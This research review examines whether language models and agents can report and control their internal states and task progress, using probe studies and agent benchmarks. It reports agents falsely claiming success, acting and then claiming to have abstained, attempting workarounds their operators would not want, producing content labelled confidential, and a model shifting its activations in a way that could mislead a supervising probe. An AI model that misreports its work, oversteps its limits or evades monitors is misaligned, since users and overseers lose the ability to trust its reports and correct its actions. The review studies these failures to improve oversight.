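A model may be able to report some of its internal states and not others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, partly through a mechanism that recognizes sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described steps it had not used.

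Researchers adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people watch a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. They chose a direction in a model's activations and measured how far first-person sentences about moral or immoral behavior moved the activations along it. They then converted each measurement to a label of 0 or 1 and showed the model example sentences with their labels. Of the directions they used, one distinguished the moral sentences from the immoral ones, and most of the others had no clear meaning.

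The model then did one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence. In explicit control, it wrote a sentence that would produce a given label. In implicit control, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations toward a given label while processing it.

Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families could do all three to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B became better at reporting as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on directions that accounted for more of the variation in its activations. Its reports were still much less accurate than an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. The model controlled its activations much more strongly when it wrote its own sentence, since the words it chose could produce the required activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and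 control only a small part of their internal activity.

A model might succeed at the reporting task without monitoring its own activations, because the labels depend on the sentences and it could learn which kinds of sentence receive a 1. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. Implicit control is harder to explain this way because the model can't choose its words, but its effects were small. The study also did not test directions for confidence or task progress, so it doesn't show whether an agent can report those. The results do give a reason to be cautious about supervising models with probes, because Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its activations along the moral direction beyond their normal range, which might mislead a probe that reads that direction.

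### Correct answers that probes detect before reasoning stops

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "double-check", and continue. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations at that point indicate that the answer is correct. They split the reasoning of six open models at such phrases and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each part.

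The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 for nearly every combination of model and problem set, and above 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The probes were also well calibrated on the kinds of problems they were trained on. They transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but poorly from mathematics to logic puzzles, where the AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.63. A probe on a similar model that had not been trained in long reasoning did much worse, so such training may strengthen the signal.

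Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when a small Llama-based reasoning model should stop. Stopping at the first answer to which the probe assigned more than an 85% chance of being right used about 24% fewer tokens than reasoning to the end, and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. With the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

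They conclude that the models contain information about correctness that they fail to use. There are two reasons to doubt that this is a control gap, although it resembles one. First, the task did not penalize long reasoning, so checking an answer that is 85% likely to be right is sensible if it occasionally catches an error. Second, the probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong. The reasoning model never had that training, and the information may be present in its activations in a form it cannot use.

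A probe may succeed partly by recognizing easy problems. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced its problems by difficulty and still found that probes could predict solution quality from the first few tokens of reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines reasoning that continues after a correct answer, and distinguishes cases where it only wastes tokens from cases where it leads the model to switch to a wrong answer.

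Probes can also decode an early answer whether or not it is correct. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning. They compared the probes with a second model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the final answer from near the start, long before the text indicated it. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probes and the second model improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the reasoning model was still working out the answer. Stopping when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

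Boppana and colleagues call the extra text on easy questions "performative" because it reads like deliberation after the model has settled on an answer. But not all of the text is performative, since reversals and sudden realizations appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction had also shifted substantially. These probes predict the model's answer, not whether it is correct, so they may detect commitment, much like the probe for Gemma 4's later decision. Zhang and colleagues' probes are better evidence of monitoring because they had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

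### Probes on agents

Similar probes can detect failure in agent tasks. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examined models that assess the state of an agent's task from its record, including records that contained a claim of success whether or not the task had succeeded. In all the cases tested, probes on open models separated success from failure with an AUROC of 0.77 to 1.00. The models' output probabilities did not reliably reflect this internal evidence. The perfect scores came from household and shopping tasks where the text contained obvious clues. The phone tasks were a harder test, on which a text-only classifier reached 0.59 and the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80. But a probe trained on artificial examples reached only 0.63 on real phone screens, so an operator would need labeled examples from the agent's actual work.

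Probes can also give early warning that a run will fail. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on two small models playing a crafting game had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. On shopping tasks, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three, while for a small Llama model it was near chance at first. As with agents' stated confidence, these scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the task or the length of the run, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) is designed to check its probes for both. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead estimates confidence from how much the activations change between an agent's reasoning, its actions and the feedback it receives.

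None of these probes shows that the agent uses the information. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats a probe's success only as evidence of when information becomes available, unless an intervention shows that the information affects the model's behavior. Stopping a model early does not meet that standard, because an outside rule ends the reasoning. A better test would be to steer a reasoning model along the direction that a correctness probe reads and see whether the model stops sooner.

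## Progress and completion reports checked against the task

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is easier to check than a confidence of 70%, which a single run can't show to be right or wrong. If the agent reports that it has canceled an order, for example, the shop's database shows whether it has. Several studies have compared such statements with the state of the environment. A mismatch is by definition a reporting gap, but we need further evidence to tell whether the agent also misjudged the task.

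### Reports at each stage of a task

Wang and colleagues surveyed how agent frameworks decide when to stop and measured how well models report their progress during a task. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, they required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four stage tags: NEEDS_INFO (gathering information), READY (about to act), POST_OBS (something changed, but work remains) or COMPLETED.

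They found the true stage at each message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state, before looking at the model's tag. The state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either of the first two tags until the state changed. In 20 of the 114 phone-support tasks, the agent had to transfer the customer to a human, and these tasks counted as complete only after the transfer.

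Eleven models attempted all the phone-support tasks. Four tagged at most 10% of their messages, so their tags provide little evidence of how they judged their progress. The table shows how often the other seven gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before any change | Work under way | Task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
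| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their replies in JSON, and the original scoring program rejected tags inside the wrapper. The figures for these two models come from scoring that disregards the wrapper. Under the original scoring, Astra scored zero at every stage, so a harness that accepts only plain tags would have received no usable reports from the model that was most accurate during the work.

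The first five models in the table did worst in the middle of the task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong tags there were for a stage they had already passed, and the rest marked the task as complete too early. The errors also persisted within a run. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 each mistagged every mid-task message in 67% of their runs that had at least two such messages. GPT-5.5 still solved one task after tagging both of its mid-task messages READY. It probably had to take account of its earlier changes to finish the task, so a wrong tag doesn't always mean that the agent misjudged its progress.

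How researchers measure progress reports also affects the results. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents operating app screens estimated their progress at every step, and 87.4% of the estimates matched human annotators' judgments. But they also cite a pilot study in which a long-running agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, although most cycles brought no measurable gain.

### Finished work reported as unfinished

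The newest models were accurate during the work but less accurate after finishing it. Claude Opus 5, which Wang and colleagues scored on 106 of the tasks, gave the correct tag in 94.7% of messages while work remained and in 63.6% after completion. Every wrong tag that Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra gave after completion was for an earlier stage.

Astra made most of its errors in two situations. After transferring a customer to a human, it didn't use COMPLETED in any of 18 messages, perhaps because a transfer doesn't solve the customer's problem. On the other tasks, it didn't use COMPLETED in any of the 42 messages it sent before the customer wrote something like "fixed" or "thanks". All 65 of its correct completion tags were among the remaining 75 messages.

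This pattern is consistent with caution, since the agent may depend on the customer to find out whether the repair worked, whereas the scoring program reads the phone's state directly. Waiting for confirmation would then be reasonable, even though the tag doesn't match the environment. Wang and colleagues detected the confirmations by keyword and don't conclude that caution caused the errors. Whatever the cause, a harness that waits for COMPLETED would keep such an agent running after the task was done.

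### Telling the model the true stage

Real conversations differ from model to model, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a wrong report. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each script fixes everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own earlier messages. In one example, a user has asked the agent to move a meeting and notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but not sent the notices, so it must report that work remains. It can fail by calling the next tool instead of reporting, leaving out the tag, formatting it wrongly or naming the wrong stage.

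Six of the seven models in the main test were 29 to 89 percentage points more likely to report correctly after finishing the task than before. Qwen3.5-35B reported correctly 98% of the time after finishing, but at most 22% at any earlier stage. In most failures, the model omitted the tags or made a tool call instead of reporting. Models reported the wrong stage in about 14% of responses after the first step and less than 2% elsewhere.

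Not knowing the stage can't be the only reason the models failed. When Wang and colleagues stated the true stage in the model's context, the improvement covered no more than a sixth of the gap in the six models with a clear gap, even at the upper confidence limits. Letting the model use the same fixed tag every time, so that it didn't need to judge the stage at all, didn't generally help either.

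The result applies mainly to the kind of failure that StageIF produced. A hint about the stage can't correct a tag that the model never writes. The experiment doesn't show whether the same hint would help on τ²-bench, where the older models usually did write a tag but named a stage they had already passed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reporting competes with continuing to act. At the two points where a tool call was available or pending, a reminder just before the response reduced missing tags from 25% to 17% of responses, but tool calls in place of a report stayed at about half. Some of this behavior has little to do with tags, because two of nine models called a tool instead of writing a message about half the time even when nobody had asked for a tag. An agent that skips a report to do the next step may still have judged its progress correctly.

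Omitting a report can stop a task. Wang and colleagues tested eight models in a harness that ended the run whenever a message lacked the required tag. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs, while false completion tags ended 1.6%.

When a model left out the tag, the researchers also tried asking it for the stage in a separate question. Models answered correctly in 98% of 2,654 requests, but the correct answer was always NEEDS_INFO, so a model that always gave that answer would have been right every time. The question didn't correct wrong reports. In 820 cases from six models, the model had reported completion with work remaining, and it did so again every time it was asked. Removing the earlier tag from the conversation hardly changed this, so the models weren't just repeating what they had written. They may have misjudged the stage or understood "completed" differently from the researchers.

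### When another system will do the remaining step

One experiment shows how much the meaning of "completed" could matter. At the point in each script where the first step was done and the second was not, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the second step and added a field stating that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, but the share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The rate rose for every model, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

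Part of the rise came from models reporting more often. They included a tag in 31% of responses before the changes and 76% after, and 85% of the later tags were COMPLETED. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is not certain that the missing tool caused the rise. In a follow-up with eight models, they varied the two changes separately, and each increased false completion.

A model might have used COMPLETED to mean that it had nothing left to do. Wang and colleagues defined the tag to mean that the whole task was finished, so the reports were wrong, but the models may have judged their own part correctly. In the meeting example, though, a user who reads "completed" will assume that the participants know about the new time. An agent whose task is blocked may face the same ambiguity with no other system to take over.

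### Checks aimed at the wrong target

An agent can also test its work, see the test pass and still be wrong about whether the task is done. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 tasks, each of which was to get a published paper's code running on a fresh cloud machine. The agents received the paper and the code, and were told to run a simple test and write a file describing the setup. A hidden program then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments and checked the output.

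The five models, all in the OpenHands harness, solved between 8% and 51% of the tasks. The agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves, before reaching a time or step limit. They reported success in 60 of these and partial success in 32. Wang, Qian and colleagues count both as mismatches with the hidden check, but "partial" can be an honest description of an unfinished job. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini couldn't adapt an old database program to modern software libraries, so it stopped and reported partial success. Only one of the 33 runs that agents ended with a partial report passed the check, so these reports were a useful warning.

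The three strongest models, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never gave that warning in a failed run. They ended 32 of their failed runs themselves and reported success in all 32. The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.20, reported success in 28 of 70. The stronger models failed less often, but their reports did not help identify the failed runs they ended themselves.

In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent had made a meaningful check, such as running a script or a training command from the paper's code. One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models by training a small number of parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's library, tested it on a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The hidden program ran the paper's own training script, which crashed because the agent had not installed a package the script needed. The agent had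 good evidence that the library worked but treated this as evidence that the experiment would run.

This is a monitoring gap, though the study's design probably enlarged it. The researchers asked for a simple test and didn't tell the agents which experiment would count. But a toy model leaves out much of what the AdaLoRA experiment needs. Repeating the toy test would have made the agent more confident without making it more likely to find the missing package. Wang, Qian and colleagues recommend that agents instead work out and run a small version of the paper's actual experiment.

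### Forged success messages

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested how agents handle false evidence, rather than the true but incomplete evidence agents had in DeployBench. They built seven websites and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a change such as a hidden button, a server error or a forged success message. They scored only the data stored on the site, regardless of what the agent claimed. When a success message was forged, the site confirmed the agent's action but saved nothing, which the agent could discover by looking at the relevant page again.

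Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs that showed them forged success messages. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, received a forged confirmation and declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task on the normal site. The six agents also failed about 44% of tasks on the normal sites, so the forged messages didn't cause all of the failures.

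Yin and colleagues tested six agents on websites they had altered to cause trouble. Across all types of alteration, they classified 75% of the agents' failures as "belief failures", in which the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. This share excludes about 250 failures that fitted none of their categories, and including them lowers it to about 66%. Declaring a run finished also doesn't prove that the agent believed it had succeeded, because an agent could do so without claiming success. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. Because the websites were altered to cause trouble, these rates don't estimate how often such declarations are wrong in ordinary use.

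People coped better than the agents with the same kinds of change. Their first-attempt success rate fell 10 points, from 76% to 66%, on 140 of the tasks, while the agents' rates fell 18 to 28 points on the full set. A careful user could therefore work around most of the changes. An agent that accepts a forged confirmation acts consistently with what it has seen, so the fault is in its monitoring, which stops before the agent has checked the result.

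Agents can also wrongly report that a task is impossible. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people who used an agent to operate desktop programs for three weeks. When one participant asked for custom margins in Microsoft Word, the agent failed to find the setting and reported that it didn't exist. Such a report may lead a user to give up on something the program can do, and a user who can't see the screen has fewer ways to notice the mistake.

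### Scoring the work and the claim separately

Most benchmarks give a single score for success, which doesn't show whether the agent failed at the work or at reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately for 20 models in 1,000 simulated household episodes. In a typical episode, the agent must find a lamp and turn it on. It sees only what is visible from its own position and receives no signal that an action has worked. It must end the episode with a report, such as "success", "fail" or "on", which a program compares with the true state of the simulation.

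Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in nearly the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. However, Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL.

Other models often falsely reported success. GPT-5.4 ended 54% of its episodes this way, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 70%. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misjudged the scene, or it may have used the report to end the episode regardless of the state of the task. Chen and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

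They then told the agents after each action whether an object was too far away or something was blocking the path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its rate of both reaching it and reporting it correctly rose by 13.0 points. The share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported success rose by only 0.9 points. Part of the drop in false reports came from episodes in which it made no report at all. Better information about individual actions therefore helped some models finish the task, but it did not make all of them good judges of whether they had finished.

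*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other. The agent writes programs to move the robot and can look at camera images between movements. It ends a run by calling a "done" tool and stating whether it succeeded. A hidden program then checks the result. The table divides the 75 runs of three combinations of model and harness by the checked result and the agent's claim.

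| Result and claim | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, study's own harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeded, no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, claimed failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Astra was right in 54 of the 57 runs where it claimed success (95%), while Opus 5 was right in 73% of its success claims in both harnesses. Astra's figure is higher partly because it succeeded more often, which would raise the figure even for a model that always claimed success. Failed runs that ended with a claim are more informative. Astra admitted failure in 14 of 17 such runs (82%), and Opus 5 did so in about half. The numbers are small, and Astra ran in a different harness, so the model may not account for all of the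 difference.

In the robot tasks, Astra almost never reported finished work as unfinished, although it did so in more than half of its messages after completion on τ²-bench. In the robot tasks, it could inspect the result itself, and it had to make only one claim and could choose when. Opus 5 shows a similar contrast between τ²-bench and StageIF, where its reports were correct 98.8% of the time once the task was finished. The newest models' tendency to report finished work as unfinished therefore varies by task, and it may depend on whether they can check the result themselves.

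### Continuing after the work is done

An agent can also keep working on a task it has already completed. Unlike over-persistence, which is effort on a hopeless task, this effort is unnecessary, but it takes time and can undo the result. In the household study, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, and in 201 of them it used up its remaining steps without making a report. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 4 of the roughly 577 episodes in which it reached the goal.

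After reaching the goal, InternVL spent most of its steps moving around the house. When the models reported correctly, they did so on average one or two steps after reaching the goal, so they weren't generally slow to report. Trouble moving around doesn't seem to explain the missing reports either. When Chen and colleagues told InternVL about obstacles, it hit them 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but failed to report about as often as before.

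In the robot tasks, the newer models were much less likely to keep working after they had finished. Opus 5 reached a limit without claiming completion in 1 of its 37 successful runs in one harness and 3 of 34 in the other, and Astra never did. Some of these runs may have involved no unnecessary work, since an agent that finishes just before the limit has no time to report it.

A run without a completion claim doesn't show that the agent knew it had finished. InternVL had only camera images and may not have recognized that it had reached the goal. Lyu and colleagues count runs without a claim separately from wrong claims, because a run that a limit cuts short doesn't reveal the agent's final judgment. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 runs, 69 of which ended at a limit, so those runs provide almost no evidence about how well it judges completion.

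Researchers could copy a run at the moment the agent reaches the goal and ask the copy whether the task is complete. The question wouldn't affect the original run. If the copy usually answered yes while the original kept working, a control gap would be the more likely explanation.

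## Experiments with tasks the agent cannot finish

It is hard to show that an agent should have stopped working on a solvable task, because it may have been close to success. Researchers avoid this problem by taking a task the agent could otherwise do and adding an obstacle that only someone else can remove, such as a folder the agent has no permission to change. The agent should then stop and report the obstacle. Researchers can also mark the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to know it is blocked, and examine what it does afterward.

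### Marking when the evidence is sufficient

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench, a benchmark of this kind. They combined 102 software repair tasks from ten Python projects with twelve kinds of obstacle and gave each agent up to 80 steps. Eight model configurations produced 19,371 trajectories, including runs without obstacles.

The right response depends on the obstacle. In six conditions, the agent faces a persistent barrier, such as a read-only file system, and needs outside help. Three conditions prevent testing but still allow a repair, so the agent should save its changes and report that it could not test them. Two involve temporary faults that clear when the agent retries. In the last, the reported bug is already gone. An agent will therefore fail on the temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and on the persistent barriers if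 it never gives up.

Each barrier has its own rule for what counts as sufficient evidence. If an administrator account owns the source files, the agent must have tried and failed to edit them, and either seen who owns them or failed to change their permissions. For a missing package, it must have seen the import fail and tried to install or download the package. For a lost connection, it needs three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. The agents never saw these rules, which a program applied to the recorded tool calls and results.

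Without a special tool for requesting help, agents collected enough evidence of the barrier in 98.6% of the runs with persistent barriers, but used up all 80 steps in 33.5%. They had enough evidence after about 7.5 steps on average, then made about 39 more tool calls. The completion tool let them stop and state that they had not verified their work, and they ended 51% of the runs this way. In most of the remaining 15% or so, they called the completion tool without stating this. An audit of 5,674 claims of successful verification from across the study established whether the claim was true in only 54 cases, so the rate of false claims is unknown.

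| Model | Solved without obstacles | Calls after sufficient evidence | Used all steps | Used all steps, with help tool | Requested help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 11 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56 | 41% | under 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 60 | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
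| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 68 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 22 | under 1% | under 1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 15 | under 1% | 0% | 20% |

Apart from the first column, the table covers persistent barriers. Four of the eight models account for nearly all the runs that used up their steps, so the average of 33.5% does not describe any one model well. These four also persisted in different ways. After losing the connection early in a run, Kimi repeated itself in 79% of the calls it made once the evidence was sufficient, while Haiku did so in 6% and mostly tried something new. In 3.8% of runs, agents attempted workarounds that their operators would not want, always after the evidence was sufficient.

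Continuing sometimes led to a correct fix. In a later experiment on other repair tasks, Qwen3-Coder 30B wrote a correct patch without asking for help in 46 of the 90 missing-package runs with a known outcome. It could fix the bug even though it could not run the affected code. But Qwen solved none of the tasks with the other five barriers until the researchers removed the obstacle. Missing packages account for only 6% of the persistent-barrier runs in the main experiment, so they cannot explain much of the over-persistence.

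Agents did worse when the bug was already gone. They were supposed to report this and leave the code unchanged, but did so in only 11% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up all its steps in 55% of these runs.

### Giving agents a way to ask for help

Chen, Zhao and colleagues repeated every run with an added tool for handing the task to a person. Using it ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle, what the agent had tried and what help it needed. In pairs of persistent-barrier runs where the evidence became sufficient in both versions, the share that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls after the evidence became sufficient fell from 39 to 17.5. The tool changed what agents did once they had sufficient evidence, which they reached at almost exactly the same point in both versions.

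The effect may not come from the help tool alone, because the prompt also instructed agents to use it for persistent infrastructure problems. That instruction could have helped them interpret the errors or let them know that the operator would accept an unfinished task. Agents were still slow to stop. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a library whose source files it could not change. With the basic tools, it had enough evidence at step 13 that it could not finish, but it continued to step 80. With the help tool, it had enough evidence at step 12 but did not ask for help until step 43.

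The tool also caused some agents to give up too early. In 816 runs with a temporary connection fault, agents handed off ten tasks that they could have continued after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi, and all ten ended without a patch. Across both kinds of temporary fault, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although this difference could be due to chance. The file editor was the first tool to fail in all ten handoffs. In the 14 other runs where these two models encountered the fault in the editor, they kept working and produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the tests.

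Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so the researchers tested a reminder on it with 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The harness checked for patterns such as a refused edit, files owned by an administrator and a failed attempt to change permissions. When it found one, it listed these observations, prompted the model to review what it could still do, and offered a partly completed ticket. If the model requested help, a script removed the obstacle and let it resume. Across the five barriers that block repair, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and final success rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

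When Qwen could not change the source files, its requests for help rose from 4 under the old harness to 79 under the new one, in 102 runs. When it lost its connection, the harness sent no reminders, and Qwen asked for help in 62 runs under the old harness and 59 under the new one. The reminders contained no new facts about the obstacle, so Qwen already had the information it needed. It may not have connected its observations, which would be a monitoring gap, or it may have understood them without thinking to ask for help, which would be a control gap. The reminders could have corrected either gap.

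A request for help also has to be useful to the person who receives it. GPT-5.6 Terra, as judge, rated 74% of the tickets from the main experiment as sufficient to act on. Nearly all identified the obstacle and the help required, but 36% described the agent's progress incompletely. People did not check these ratings, and the judge was one of the models under test.

### Seeing the evidence and naming the obstacle

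In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) required the agent itself to identify the obstacle. They altered command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and retail tasks from τ²-bench so that the agent, GPT-5.5, could not properly complete them. In one task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Other tasks contained conflicting instructions or an obstacle that the agent could discover only after starting.

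To pass a blocked task, the agent had to identify the true obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. On 64 command-line tasks, it identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%) but met all the conditions in only 26 (40.6%). In the other 28 runs where it identified the obstacle, it still failed. Not all of these failures were over-persistence, because an agent also failed if it stopped without filing the required notice or gave the wrong reason in it.

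The agent had to file the notice itself. In a separate test, the researchers let the harness write the notice, and the harness produced valid ones for 53 of the 64 tasks. A score that ignored who wrote the notice would have credited the model with a decision the harness made.

The recognition rates in the two studies measure different things. ImpasseBench's 98.6% is the share of cases in which sufficient evidence had appeared in the tool results. An agent could receive this evidence and still think another attempt would work. The Salesforce study's 84.4% is the share in which the agent's own trace contained specific cues pointing to the obstacle. This is better evidence of monitoring, but it doesn't establish that the agent believed the task was impossible, because an agent may name an obstacle while expecting to get around it, or mention it as one of several possibilities.

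Suppose an agent has sufficient evidence in each of 100 runs that it cannot finish the task. It names the obstacle in 84 runs, concludes in 60 that it cannot finish, and stops in 50 of those 60. It continues in the other 50 runs. In ten of these, it has concluded that it cannot finish but continues anyway, which is a control gap. In the remaining 40, it has misjudged the task. Neither study measured the agent's conclusion during the run, so their results cannot separate these two cases. Questioning a copy of the run, as suggested for completed tasks, would help.

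Chen, Hayashi and colleagues asked the model for the probability that a task was feasible, but separately from the runs they scored. On command-line tasks, these probabilities distinguished feasible from blocked tasks with an AUROC of 0.89, so the model can judge feasibility fairly well when asked. This makes a control gap more plausible, but the agent may not have made the same judgment while working.

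### Changing the harness

The Salesforce team then tested whether a better harness could close the gap without retraining the model. A second copy of GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the agent's prompts, control flow and stopping behavior. Over eight rounds, the researchers tested three proposals per round and kept the harness with the best score. One search rewarded only correct handling of blocked tasks, while the other also rewarded solving feasible ones. The table shows scores before and after each search, on the same tasks the researchers used to choose the harness.

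| Tasks used in the search | Reward for blocked tasks only | Reward for both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Command line, blocked | 45% → 94% | 53% → 77% |
| Command line, feasible | Not scored | 56% → 72% |
| Retail, blocked | 42% → 61% | 41% → 52% |
| Retail, feasible | Not scored | 41% → 63% |

These gains mostly failed to carry over to new retail tasks. The harness from the first search handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks correctly, no more than the original harness, and success on new feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. The harness from the second search solved 59% of the feasible tasks and handled 10 of the blocked ones correctly, a difference from the original that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not test the chosen command-line harnesses on new blocked tasks, so the rise from 45% to 94% may reflect overfitting to the search tasks.

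Obstacles that appeared only during the work remained the hardest. All three retail harnesses failed on all 11 new tasks of this kind, even when the researchers did not require the correct reason. This limits how useful the search is to agents in practice, since real obstacles often appear only after work has started.

Asking the agent to reconsider had mixed results. On retail tasks, one neutral challenge led it to correct 58% of its wrong judgments about feasibility and reverse only 2.5% of its right ones. On command-line tasks, when the agent had failed to abandon a blocked task, the challenge never led it to a fully correct response.

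### Acting before discovering the problem

An agent can also do harm by acting before it has found the obstacle. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one respect, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, so the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. An agent that always acts or always abstains gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter right on average.

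Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models but handled only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks where they should act and abstained on 59% of those where they should not. In some runs, an agent canceled a flight before discovering that it could not make the requested new booking, which left the simulated traveler with no flight. The agent could have kept the original booking if it had checked first.

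These failures do not all have the same cause. In the categories where the problem appears only during the work, agents had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of their failures. In the rest, they had not, so better use of the results alone would not have helped. Even in the 74%, the agent may not have understood what it saw. The evidence that it understood is clearer in some cases, such as one where GPT-5.4 quoted a label marking material as confidential and then produced the protected content anyway.

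Separating what agents did from what they said also reveals reporting gaps. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took no forbidden action but failed to explain that they were declining. In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have abstained. In the first case, agents may have judged and acted correctly but left the user uninformed. The second case is more dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage.

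### Detecting a change and responding badly

An agent that has identified a problem can respond too strongly or too weakly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Hidden changes, such as port congestion or a rise in demand, affected costs. Each week the agent saw noisy signs of these changes, explained what it thought was happening and placed an order.

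These tasks are not blocked, so the researchers needed another standard for good action. They built a reference policy that estimates the hidden conditions from the same observations as the agent and selects orders by simulating possible futures. They also ran a simple policy that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the warning signs. The skill score compares the agent's total cost with both:

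skill = (simple policy's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (simple policy's cost − reference cost)

In one episode, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple policy, Sonnet saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Sonnet's score was 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay | Skill | Ran short in correctly diagnosed weeks |
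|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 34% |
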